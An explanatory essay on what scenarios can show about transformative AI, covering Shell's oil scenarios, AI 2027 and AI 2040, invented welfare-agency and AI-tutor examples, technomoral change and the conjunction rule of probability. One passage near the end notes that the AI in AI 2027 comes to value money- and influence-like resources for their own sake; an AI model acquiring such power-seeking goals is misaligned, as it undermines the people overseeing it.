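# Scenarios for speculative technologies: what they can and cannot show about transformative AI

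## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is a described course of events leading to a possible future, with or without a claim that it is likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, that events can confirm or refute. Some authors offer a scenario as their forecast, so the two overlap, but others insist that theirs is not a prediction. Military planners wrote scenarios during the Cold War, oil companies and governments later adopted the method, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now write scenarios about machines that nobody has built yet.

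People use scenarios when they have little past data to work from. An insurer can estimate next year's house fires from last year's, but nobody can yet observe the mature form, uses or effects of a speculative technology. Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is one such technology. Anyone discussing what it would do to schools or armies must either argue in general terms or describe something that has not happened.

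Specialists disagree on how much the word "scenario" covers, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) notes that scholars of the subject admit to the confusion. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the methods, traces part of it to two habits. Writers equate scenario development, which produces stories about the future, with scenario planning, which is a complete foresight study. They also call any description of an alternative future a scenario, while a narrower usage reserves the word for stories. According to Hughes, most typologies follow the narrower usage in requiring a scenario to describe a succession of events through time, not just an isolated vision. This requirement is useful because it makes the writer explain how a future comes about. A story about a school with no teachers in 2040, for example, has to explain who dismissed them and why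 parents accepted it, which a picture of the school could leave out.

### One subject in four forms

Examples about AI tutors, programs that explain a subject and answer a pupil's questions, can show the differences. All the figures and events in the examples are invented.

An illustrative use case is a specific present-day or near-term application that an author picks to show how a technology might be used, without knowing whether it is typical. For example, a tutoring program detects that a twelve-year-old girl struggling with fractions is adding the denominators, and gives her exercises on that mistake. The case shows one thing the program might do, but it gives no date and no estimate of how many pupils would use the program this way.

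A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. If 20% of schools use AI tutors in 2026 and the share rises by five percentage points a year, 40% will use them in 2030. A different share in 2030 would mean that an assumption was wrong, but the arithmetic would still be correct. The person who did the calculation need not believe that the rise will continue.

"There is a 70% chance that at least 40% of schools will use AI tutors by the end of 2030" is a forecast. One outcome cannot show whether 70% was the right number, but over many claims made with 70% confidence, about seven in ten should come true. If only three in ten do, the forecaster has been overconfident.

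Here is a scenario on the same subject:

> In 2027 a school district that cannot find enough mathematics teachers gives every pupil an AI tutor for homework. Marks rise in the first year. By the second winter teachers notice that pupils have stopped asking one another for help, and a group of parents demands to see the records of their children's conversations with the tutor. The company that runs it refuses. The district cancels the contract in 2030, and the families who can afford the tutor pay for it themselves.

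The story has no probability attached, and its author need not claim that it will happen. It adds causal links between events. The shortage of teachers explains the purchase, the purchase changes how pupils treat one another, and the cancellation leaves poorer families worse off than richer ones. A critic can challenge each link, for example by asking whether the company would really refuse, whereas the projection and the forecast contain no such links.

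### What will, could and should happen

A predictive scenario describes what its author expects to happen, an exploratory scenario what could happen, and a normative scenario what should happen. The school district's story could serve as any of them. A predictive scenario would present the cancelled contract as the most likely outcome. An exploratory study would set it beside other stories, perhaps one in which the company opens its records and the scheme spreads. A normative scenario would start from a desirable result, such as help at home for every pupil, and describe the purchases and laws that would lead to it.

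A scenario's type therefore depends on what the author claims for the story, and it determines which criticisms are fair. A normative scenario can be criticized because its plan could not work or its goal is a bad one, but not because governments did something else. An author who set out to predict cannot excuse wrong predictions afterwards by saying that the aim was only to make people think.

Different schools of planners came to favour different types of scenario. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes an American approach that assigned likelihoods to outcomes and a French one, begun by Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, that focused on what should happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both approaches and put plausibility first. Exploratory work on AI follows Shell's approach. For example, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025)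 describes five plausible futures for policymakers, including one in which AI capabilities plateau.

"Possible", "plausible" and "probable" mean different things. An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. For example, every school in Europe could abandon its AI tutors on the same Tuesday. Plausibility is the judgement that a course of events is coherent and could happen. The Tuesday story becomes plausible only when someone supplies a reason for the coincidence, such as a court ruling. That does not make it probable, because probability concerns how often such a thing would happen, and the reason may itself be rare. Plausibility also depends on who is judging. A head teacher and a software salesman may well disagree about whether the company would refuse to open its records, and so find different versions of the story convincing.

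### From war planning to oil

SRI's *Scenario planning* says that Herman Kahn is widely credited with scenario planning. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the military. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, his best-known book, *On Thermonuclear War*, described a series of hypothetical wars, with estimates of the dead and accounts of how the survivors would live and rebuild. He had no real cases to study, because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war.

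Kahn went on to found the Hudson Institute. *The Use of Scenarios*, an early Hudson text, defines a scenario as an attempt to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation being studied. One reason it gives for using scenarios is that they can serve as artificial case histories where real examples are few. It also recommends them as a discipline, because telling the story of a crisis forces an analyst to work through details that can be avoided in abstract analysis.

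The same text replies to the complaint that scenarios may be so far from reality as to mislead. It says that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that critics should direct the charge at particular scenarios rather than at the method. This reply is incomplete, because a story that makes no claim about likelihood can still draw attention to one danger at the expense of another. The institute also concedes, in its own list of benefits, that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out. In the RAND paper *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) complained of another weakness. Defence scenarios usually began with a crisis or war that the user had already designated, so the writer had only to work out how events could lead to it.

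Shell's planners took the idea from Kahn. Two of them, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, attended a 1967 exercise at Hudson that looked ahead to the year 2000, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from Shell's scenario archives. Wack, who headed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers learn to trust forecasts because they are often right. But forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail at the major shifts for which a company needs them most.

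Wack's first attempt at an alternative failed too. The four scenarios of 1971 covered a wide range and were internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them. Wack decided that they only quantified uncertainties everyone could already see. He then separated what was uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can know that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. For the oil market, his team looked at each exporting country's reserves and at how much revenue its economy could use. No country had plenty of both, so the countries with the most oil would soon have little reason to sell more, and the steady growth in supply that Shell was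 counting on would not come.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. In one family, oil supplies broke down around 1975. In the other, enough oil kept flowing, and these scenarios were meant to show managers how much they would have to believe for business to go on as usual. The team called one of them the "three miracles". It required huge discoveries in all the oil regions at once, although Shell's exploration staff gave each region only a 30% chance. It also required that producing countries run down their reserves to suit their customers, and that no war or accident ever create a need for spare capacity. This future was possible, but hardly anyone who had read the conditions could still find it plausible.

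The presentation went well, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that a good document was the wrong goal. "Our real target was the microcosms of our decision makers," he wrote, meaning the mental models of the world on which managers act. Oxford's scenario teachers still work this way. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues first draw out a firm's "ghost scenario", the unspoken assumptions about the future behind its current strategy, and then build scenarios to challenge it.

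Wack's work did involve some prediction. By his own account, his team regarded the disruption as certain by 1973 and said it was unsure only about the date, the size of the price rise and how the various players would react. Wilkinson and Kupers attach the motto "plausible, not probable" to Shell, but it fits the company's later practice better than its work in 1973, the year that made the method famous.

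### Who tells the Shell story

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo and prices soared. Shell's planners had warned of something like it, and their success became the standard argument for scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an American government report's estimate that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed were derived from Shell's process.

However, most of these accounts come from people who worked for Shell. Wack ran the operation he describes. Wilkinson was on the company's scenario team, Kupers was an executive there, and they based their account on interviews with its veterans. Shell (2013) is the company's own anniversary book. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005), a much-used review, has three authors, two of whom were Shell economists at the time. *Ghost in a Shell* adds that the historians who wrote the official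 company history were on Shell's payroll. It argues that the scenarios were also meant to persuade governments and the public that the oil companies had a future.

*A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) is the least flattering insider account. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, in one named "Energy Crisis". His own longer-term guess had been $10 to $12, and he says the actual rise matched what he expected. On these figures, the planners were right that prices would rise but greatly underestimated the increase. The accounts also conflict over "the Rapids", the planners' celebrated image of the turbulence ahead. Wack applies the name to the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says it first appeared in a report of October 1974, a year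 after the embargo. Jefferson was not yet at Shell in 1973 and cannot settle the matter, but the phrase may have acquired an earlier date in the retelling, which is a reason to read the rest of the accounts with care.

He also recalls a decision that turned out badly. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of energy, and the head of planning later said that the team's work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear business, Gulf General Atomics. It sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built at a profit.

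Some of the story has support from outside Shell. Madureira (2014), in *Waiting for the Energy Crisis*, credits Wack and Newland, along with the American official James Akins, with coming close to anticipating the crisis. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, dates Shell's predictions of trouble from the oil-producing states to the late 1960s. The claim that Shell's planners saw power passing to the producers is therefore fairly secure. The larger claim, that scenarios made Shell better managed than its rivals, rests on anecdotes. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its excess oil in 1981, shortly before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling. Such anecdotes can't show whether Shell benefited from good scenarios, good traders or good luck.

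### Three AI scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. The story includes American controls on chip exports, an AI that beats people at the board game Diplomacy, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo tried to make it as realistic as he could, which makes it a predictive scenario, though he admits that he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted.

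The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, 2025), was published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to AI that surpasses human abilities, and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. This scenario is also predictive ("Our goal is predictive accuracy"), but its writers added the slowdown ending after finishing the race because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. They explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Their medians, the years by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived,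 were somewhat later.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a normative scenario, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the scenario's authors as Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. It appeared on 9 July 2026 and runs year by year from 2027 to 2040, according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, and set up a system for checking that both sides comply. *Plan A* presents this as plausible enough to aim for. The recommendation also includes a prediction, since in the scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The case for such drastic action depends a good deal on whether that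 date is roughly right.

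## Why scenarios built on present-day use cases are speculative

Nobody can yet observe transformative AI, so writers who want to make it concrete tend to start from something a program already does in a school, hospital or office and infer what might come next. Almost everything after that starting point is conjecture, but because the starting point itself is documented, the scenario can look better supported than it is.

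### Five steps from a present use to a future society

Suppose a welfare office already uses a program to summarise applications for disability benefit, and a writer wants to describe the welfare system of 2035. The writer has to predict how the program will become more capable and then widely adopted, how courts and governments will respond, and what people will think of the result.

The evidence is best for the present use, because the office can measure how often its staff correct a summary and how much time they save. But the figures come from one office, perhaps one whose managers volunteered for the trial. A writer who applies them to the whole country assumes that other offices have similar staff and handle similar claims.

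For the gain in capability, the evidence is usually a trend, and a trend can support very different futures. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann discusses the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The minutes suggested that, with similar progress, the speed might approach that of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements fit many curves equally well, so the forecast depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses. If the speed rose by the same number of bits every year, it would reach 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it multiplied by twenty every four years, it would pass 1.4 million bits a minute.

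Nordmann also doubts that there was a trend in the first place. Spelling out words by concentrating may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts, however fast the spelling gets. Similarly, a program that summarises claims well may not be partway to deciding them.

Writers often cover adoption in half a sentence ("by 2030 every office has one"). In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on scenarios about AI and national security, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) call it unrealistic to assume that armed forces will adopt AI completely and perfectly. Innovation is slow and sometimes fails, and an American military system must also get through procurement and testing. A welfare office has its own obstacles, such as a contract with another supplier or staff who ignore the program. How quickly offices adopted earlier software is some guide, if the new program costs about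 as much and disrupts work about as little.

The evidence about how institutions will respond is weaker still, and consists mostly of analogies with how courts, unions and legislatures treated earlier technologies. Writers tend to overlook this step and so leave institutions unchanged. In a scenario set in 2035, for example, claimants appeal under today's law because the author did not consider that parliament might amend it.

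A survey can ask claimants how they would react morally if a program refused them, but they have never lived with such a program. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, criticises scenario studies for often treating moral beliefs as if technology could not influence them, and for tending to depict societies without disputes.

The finished story describes a measured error rate and an invented court ruling in the same tense, so readers can't tell where the evidence gets weaker. Vivid detail may also make the ruling seem more likely than it is.

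### A constructed example: deciding benefit claims

In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 disability claims a year, and an official spends two hours on each. Five thousand claimants appeal, and each appeal takes four hours. The agency buys a program that drafts decisions, so that an official needs only half an hour to check each draft. If nothing else changes, the work falls from 220,000 hours a year to 70,000. A hopeful scenario could describe officials using the saved time to visit people with complicated illnesses, and a gloomy one could describe mass redundancies. Both assume that the same people will keep submitting the same claims.

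Now suppose that claimants have AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for them. An agent reads the rules, asks its user about her health, requests letters from her doctor, fills in the form and appeals if the agency refuses the claim. Applying now takes ten minutes instead of the several exhausting evenings it used to take a sick person. Claims triple, the time needed to check each one rises to 45 minutes because the files are thicker, and one claimant in five appeals.

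| | Before the program | Only the agency uses AI | Claimants use AI too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hours per claim | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Appeals a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Hours per appeal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total hours | 220,000 | 70,000 | 465,000 |

With the same drafting program, the work falls by two thirds in one of the last two columns and more than doubles in the other.

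The claims themselves also change. Officials used to take a vague answer on a form as a sign that someone was confused or hiding something, and they would phone the claimant. Once AI agents fill in the forms, every answer is complete and fluent, so the writing no longer helps officials separate strong cases from weak ones. The agency may then require in-person medical examinations, which would bring back the queues. Some of the new claimants were always entitled to the money but had been too ill to apply, so a charity may welcome the same rise in claims that a finance minister sees as runaway spending. Parliament might tighten the rules, or it might abolish the form and pay people automatically from medical records. The agency would then have no decisions left to draft, and the original use case would no longer exist.

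The scenario with AI on both sides is no better supported by evidence than the scenario with AI on one. Claims might rise by a tenth or triple. But comparing the two scenarios does show that the first conclusion depends on how many people claim. With the longer checking time and the higher rate of appeals, a rise of about 42% in claims would eliminate the saving. The agency would therefore learn more by finding out how many entitled people never apply than by running another trial of the drafting program.

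### Why a use case is not a sample

Nobody can list the future uses of AI and draw a random sample from them, as a statistician could with a country's welfare offices. Scenario writers pick use cases because readers will recognise them or because they make a good story, and neither reason has much to do with how common the use will be.

Scenario writers are drawn to what programs already do because it is familiar. Montgomery and Nelson connect this with availability bias, the tendency to judge by the examples that come most easily to mind. They warn that it can narrow attention to existing machine-learning systems while people disregard newer and more disruptive applications of AI. Writers are also drawn to dramatic events, and Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such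 an attack was very unlikely. A reader could learn from those scenarios what RAND's analysts worried about, but very little about how wars begin.

Scenarios built on present-day uses can be unrepresentative even when they are carefully selected. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), a study in human–computer interaction, collected 13 candidate uses of AI and kept four: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that impersonates a dead relative, and an app for arranging one's own death. It dropped two candidates, including powered exoskeletons for workers, because their social effects seemed too narrow, and two more, including digital clones of people's minds as video game characters, because the public was hardly discussing them. These rules were sensible for a study of how to find risks. But the four remaining uses cannot show how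 risky AI uses are in general, because the study excluded cases for having too few wide effects. They also cannot represent uses that nobody has begun to discuss.

A single use case can still prove that something is possible, such as a program drafting a lawful decision on a benefit claim. It may also prompt officials and claimants to say what they would object to, even if it isn't typical.

### The price of waiting

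By the time a technology's mature uses exist and can be studied, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Early in its development, people can still influence its course, but they do not know what its consequences will be. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

The benefits agency faces the dilemma when it buys its program. Before signing, it could demand that every refusal come with reasons a claimant can check, or that the supplier open its records to the courts, but it does not yet know which demands will matter. By the time it finds out, ten years later, the program is hard to change because the agency has dismissed the officials who could decide claims without it, and every claimant's agent relies on its format.

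Researchers can gather some evidence before a technology matures. Fröhling and colleagues describe a proposal to place people in simulated future environments and observe how they behave. According to the proposal, such simulations become informative at around level 4 on a readiness scale that runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (systems in full operation). Of the four uses in Fröhling's study, the griefbot was at level 5 and the death app at level 2. Researchers could therefore learn something by having people try a simulated griefbot, but people could still only imagine the death app.

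The dilemma is a good reason to think about consequences early, but it doesn't make early thinking more accurate. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, a study of how people use the future to govern new technologies, remarks that readers often mistake the dilemma for a problem to be overcome. A more modest response is to keep alternatives open. The agency could sign a two-year contract instead of a ten-year one and keep training some officials to decide claims by hand. Both measures would be useful whether claims triple or stay level, so the agency wouldn't need to believe a particular scenario.

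### When the technology changes the values

Even a writer who knew all of a technology's consequences in advance would have to decide whether they were good or bad, and the people who live with them may disagree. Technology alters the moral norms and values by which people judge it, a process the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls technomoral change.

Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, distinguishes hard impacts from soft ones. A hard impact is a measurable harm that has an identifiable cause and that nearly everyone recognises as harm, such as the explosion of a nuclear reactor. Soft impacts are changes in people's relationships, norms and aspirations. On his account, people follow most moral rules out of routine. When a new technology unsettles a routine, people start to argue about what is right, and the argument may or may not lead to a new routine.

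His clearest example is the contraceptive pill. When it reached the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would make women licentious. Swierstra grants that their fears were well grounded, in the sense that sexual morality did change and the pill contributed substantially. But he supposes that most of his readers do not regard the change as moral corruption. Someone writing a scenario before the pill could have predicted later behaviour perfectly and still misjudged how later generations would feel about it.

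Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors examine the pill, the early pregnancy test and the concept of brain death. They argue that accounts of technomoral change have not fully explained why new technologies are so disruptive because they leave out moral uncertainty. If they are right, a scenario that replaces today's moral view with a different but equally settled one omits a stage in which people are unsure what is right.

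In the benefits example, officials today might see an application written by a program as mild cheating. After ten years of agents, they might see a claimant without an agent as disadvantaged and feel obliged to provide one, as a court provides an interpreter. A survey taken now would measure only the earlier attitude, so a writer who used it to predict a scandal in 2035 could misjudge the public mood even if every technical detail was correct.

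Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink developed a type of scenario in which morality changes along with the technology. Their *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) uses recurring patterns of moral argument to anticipate the controversies a technology might provoke, and illustrates the method with fragments of a scenario about a future pill against obesity. Boenink's *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2011) applies the approach to experiments on human beings in biomedical nanotechnology. *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, by Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink, applies it to population screening for genetic susceptibility to common diseases.

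Techno-moral scenarios correct an omission by including changes in values, but this requires further conjecture. The history of the contraceptive pill shows that values can change, but gives little indication of how they will change next time. *Future value change*, an article on how to study the values of the future, proposes that such work concentrate on "realistic possibilities" and draw more on the history of moral change. This would rule out arbitrary inventions, though several incompatible futures could still count as realistic. Techno-moral scenarios are therefore most useful for reminding readers that constant values are an assumption.

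### Nordmann's "if and then"

Scenario writers know too little, and Nordmann complains that people then argue as if they knew more. He was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, where philosophers were debating immortality and mind-reading machines, and he claimed to have found the same faulty argument again and again. The argument runs as follows, with one of his cases as the example.

1. Someone states a conditional about a technology that is at best theoretically possible. If machines could read thoughts from images of the brain, those images would threaten people's privacy.
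2. The conditional may well be true, but it leaves open whether such machines will ever exist.
3. The speaker nevertheless treats the consequence as a problem that calls for action now, for example by giving brain images special legal protection. The "if" has dropped out. Nordmann calls this step "foreshortening the conditional".
4. Nothing between the first statement and the last has made the technology more likely. The speaker has skipped the question of whether anything in present research could lead to it.
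5. Ethical concern is scarce, so whatever people spend on an incredible future they take away from existing technologies that need it.

Nordmann concludes that ethicists should reject such arguments and look at present research and technologies. His example was deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use electrodes to alter a patient's movements or mood. It was already in use, and he thought it raised more urgent questions than imaginary mind-reading.

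He contrasts this with climate change. "If warming continues, the Netherlands will be submerged" has the same grammar as the argument about brain images, but people who heard it first asked whether the trend was real and then what could slow it down, rather than starting with an ethics for life under water. The same order would suit the benefits agency. Before debating the rights of claimants whose agents negotiate with the state's agents, it could check how many people already use a program to fill in their forms.

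Nordmann makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann reads this as inferring from uncertainty that both outcomes are equally probable. That reading is somewhat harsh. Bostrom did say that assuming such AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption, but he was asking people to consider the possibility, which doesn't commit them to a probability of one half. Nordmann would be right to object if someone then demanded immediate action without further evidence.

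He also holds that some questions about enhanced humans are unintelligible, because nobody can imagine being something other than human. This claim is about human enhancement and has little bearing on a program that drafts letters.

### What survives the replies

In a chapter on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald cites Rebecca Roache's early reply in the debate. Roache argued in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and have to give up some of their most important projects. She called speculation a red herring and said that the amount of value at stake should decide where attention goes. In her view, a severe enough harm can justify preparation even when it is highly unlikely.

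Roache is right that a disaster being unlikely does not settle whether to prepare for it, but the decision depends on how unlikely it is. Suppose that a disaster would cost 10 billion euros, and that spending 20 million now would halve the damage. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the preparation saves 50 million on average and is worth buying. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it saves only half a million and is a waste. A scenario does not supply this probability, so Nordmann's question about present evidence has to be answered before Roache's calculation can begin.

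Grunwald argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that those who speculate clarify what kind of knowledge they are relying on. He calls such speculation explorative philosophy and says it can never count as applied ethics, which advises on actual decisions. In the benefits example, someone following his advice would label the measured error rate an observation and the tripling of claims an invention, and would not recommend a budget based on the invention.

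The distinction is useful but hard to apply when a single decision involves both kinds of material. An agency about to sign a ten-year contract has to assume something about how claimants will behave in the tenth year. If it declines to speculate, it will in practice assume that nothing changes, which is itself an unexamined guess.

Other critics think that Nordmann has misunderstood what scenarios are for. Urueña reports several such replies, including Boenink's that techno-moral scenarios aim to show how open the future is, not to predict it. *If and Then* itself similarly allows philosophers to take improbable stories "seriously enough to generate insights from them" provided they do not believe them. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise questions that people would otherwise never ask. None of this conflicts with Nordmann's main point, because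 asking a new question does not require claiming that anything will happen.

His logical criticism is therefore sound. A conditional gives no reason for urgency until someone provides evidence about the "if". His advice to concentrate on the present is weaker, because it ignores the Collingridge dilemma. When a safeguard takes ten years to build, people who wait until the danger is credible may start ten years too late. He is right that attention is scarce, but that is a reason to compare present problems with future ones, and sometimes the future ones will deserve more attention.

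### The opposite danger

One way to limit speculation is to keep scenarios close to the present world. Montgomery and Nelson propose two rules for this, adapted from guidelines for counterfactual history, the study of what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. The first is that a scenario should be a "minimal rewrite of the future", free of heroic assumptions and major disruptions to technology's current path, just as a good counterfactual changes as little of the past as possible. The second is that a scenario should include only events that are possible with current political and organisational capabilities. Their examples of violations are near-term breakthroughs in the scale of quantum computing, the assumption that humanity will soon reach the "singularity" (a point at which technological change becomes explosive), and machine-learning methods or datasets that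 do not exist.

These rules would have spared readers many bad predictions. Montgomery and Nelson quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, and later called his statement "complete gibberish". The rules also guard against foreshortening, because a writer limited to existing methods can rarely start from an incredible "if".

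The drawback of these rules is that they exclude large technical change. Transformative AI is by definition a major disruption, and it would very probably depend on methods that do not exist yet, so a writer who follows the rules will never describe it, whatever the evidence. If a ministry commissions twenty scenarios on these terms and none of them contains transformative AI, that result follows from the instructions and is not evidence about how likely transformative AI is.

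The rule that a scenario should be a minimal rewrite can also conflict with the rule that limits it to current capabilities. A rapid trend that continues for ten years does not disrupt the path of technology, so it meets the first rule. But it may lead to organisations and machines far beyond anything that exists today, which the second rule excludes. The two rules give nearly the same answer for a slow-moving technology, but for a fast-moving one the writer has to decide whether "minimal" means close to the present situation or close to the present rate of change.

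Small technical changes can still cause large social ones. In the benefits example, the agents need to do little more than fill in forms and send letters, yet they overturn the agency's plans. Montgomery and Nelson leave room for such cases, because they also want scenarios to be creative enough to produce lessons beyond their narrow scope. They warn that availability bias can confine people to existing systems, but their own rules, applied strictly, would require scenarios to stay within those systems.

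Fröhling and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers often stay close to the present even when no rule requires it. They write that foresight methods in human–computer interaction typically start from concrete contexts of use and short time horizons, which limits what these methods can reveal about distant or society-wide consequences. They rely on a 2025 analysis by Sanchez and co-authors, who found that the field's research on futures is constrained by what seems technologically plausible today. Studies that look 10 to 50 years ahead are rare, and researchers seldom follow effects from one domain into another, for example from family life into the courts.

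Fröhling and colleagues tried to find a wider range of consequences by using language models to simulate workshop participants. The simulated participants used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people write down the direct consequences of a technology, then the consequences of those, and so on. For the griefbot, one chain led from families talking to a dead relative's avatar, to lawsuits over its misuse, to overloaded courts. For each of the four uses, thirty runs produced 86 to 110 consequences, which the researchers condensed into 27 to 47 distinct risks. They also ran sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople. The experts identified fewer risks than the simulated participants did, and these were typically less systemic, meaning that they spread less widely through society. But the specialists who rated the results judged the experts' risks more likely.

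Those ratings are opinions about the future, so they cannot show which group was right. They fit the trade-off in Montgomery and Nelson's rules, since the people who stayed closer to the familiar gained credibility but lost scope. The language models' list is longer, but that doesn't make it less speculative. A model can generate a chain of events from a griefbot to a crisis in the courts in a few seconds, but someone still has to find out whether families would sue.

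## How probable a scenario can be, alone or in a set

Even if families did sue over a griefbot, the courts would be overloaded only if the lawsuits were numerous and governments failed to appoint more judges. The probability that all the events in a scenario happen is its joint probability. Each event a writer adds lowers this probability or leaves it unchanged.

### Multiplying along a chain

In the invented story of the school district, parents demand the records of their children's conversations with the AI tutor, and the company refuses. Suppose that parents would make this demand in 50 out of 100 such districts, and that the company would refuse in 60% of those cases. Both events then happen in 30 districts out of 100. Writing P for probability, the rule for any two events A and B is

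P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where "B given A" means that B happens in a world where A has happened. To add a third event, C, one can treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the rule again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A chain of any length works the same way. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9 once all the earlier steps have happened, the joint probability is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the joint probability is about 0.11.

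| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A scenario can never be more probable than its least probable part. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and describe it as perhaps the most basic law of probability, though people often break it when they judge by intuition.

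The numbers in the table must be conditional on the earlier steps. Critics of a scenario often estimate each step separately and multiply the results, which gives the wrong probability when the steps have a common cause. Take three events from the benefits example: claims triple, one claimant in five appeals, and the agency brings back in-person medical examinations. Suppose there is an even chance that most claimants will have AI agents. If they do, each event has a probability of 0.8, and if they don't, each has a probability of 0.1. Each event considered alone therefore has a probability of 0.45, and multiplying the three figures gives 9%. But the events tend to happen together. If they are independent given whether most claimants have agents, their joint probability is about 26%, nearly three times as high.

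Multiplying the probabilities of a story's parts can also overstate how likely the story is. A story might need one AI developer to be more than a year ahead of everyone else and the two leading developers to be level. Either could easily happen, but not both at once.

A critic can also make a future look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Splitting each of ten steps into two should not change the joint probability, so each step with a probability of 0.9 must become two steps with probabilities of about 0.95. A critic who keeps using 0.9 for all twenty steps will get 12% instead of 35% for the same story.

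### Why every detailed future is improbable

Any exact sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, yet twenty tosses always produce one such sequence. The actual course of events, past or future, is also very improbable when described in enough detail, so a low joint probability cannot by itself refute a scenario.

*AI 2027* is less probable because it is detailed. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail. For example, the AI in the story comes to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, as money and influence are for people. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. By the conjunction rule, the whole story can't be more probable than that. But any other specific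 goal would have been unlikely too, and without one, readers couldn't have followed why the AI acts as it does.

A more useful criticism compares the story with equally detailed alternatives, or looks for a step that has almost no chance of happening. An outcome can also be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. The school district might cancel its contract because the company hides its records, but it might also run out of money or find a cheaper tutor. The probability of a cancellation is the sum over all such routes (counting each possible history once), so it could be 30% even if the story as told has a probability of 1%. Someone who shows that *AI 2027* is improbable as written has therefore said little about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030. The same reasoning limits what *AI 2027* can establish, because a believable story of how superintelligence arrives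 doesn't show that all the routes together have a substantial probability.

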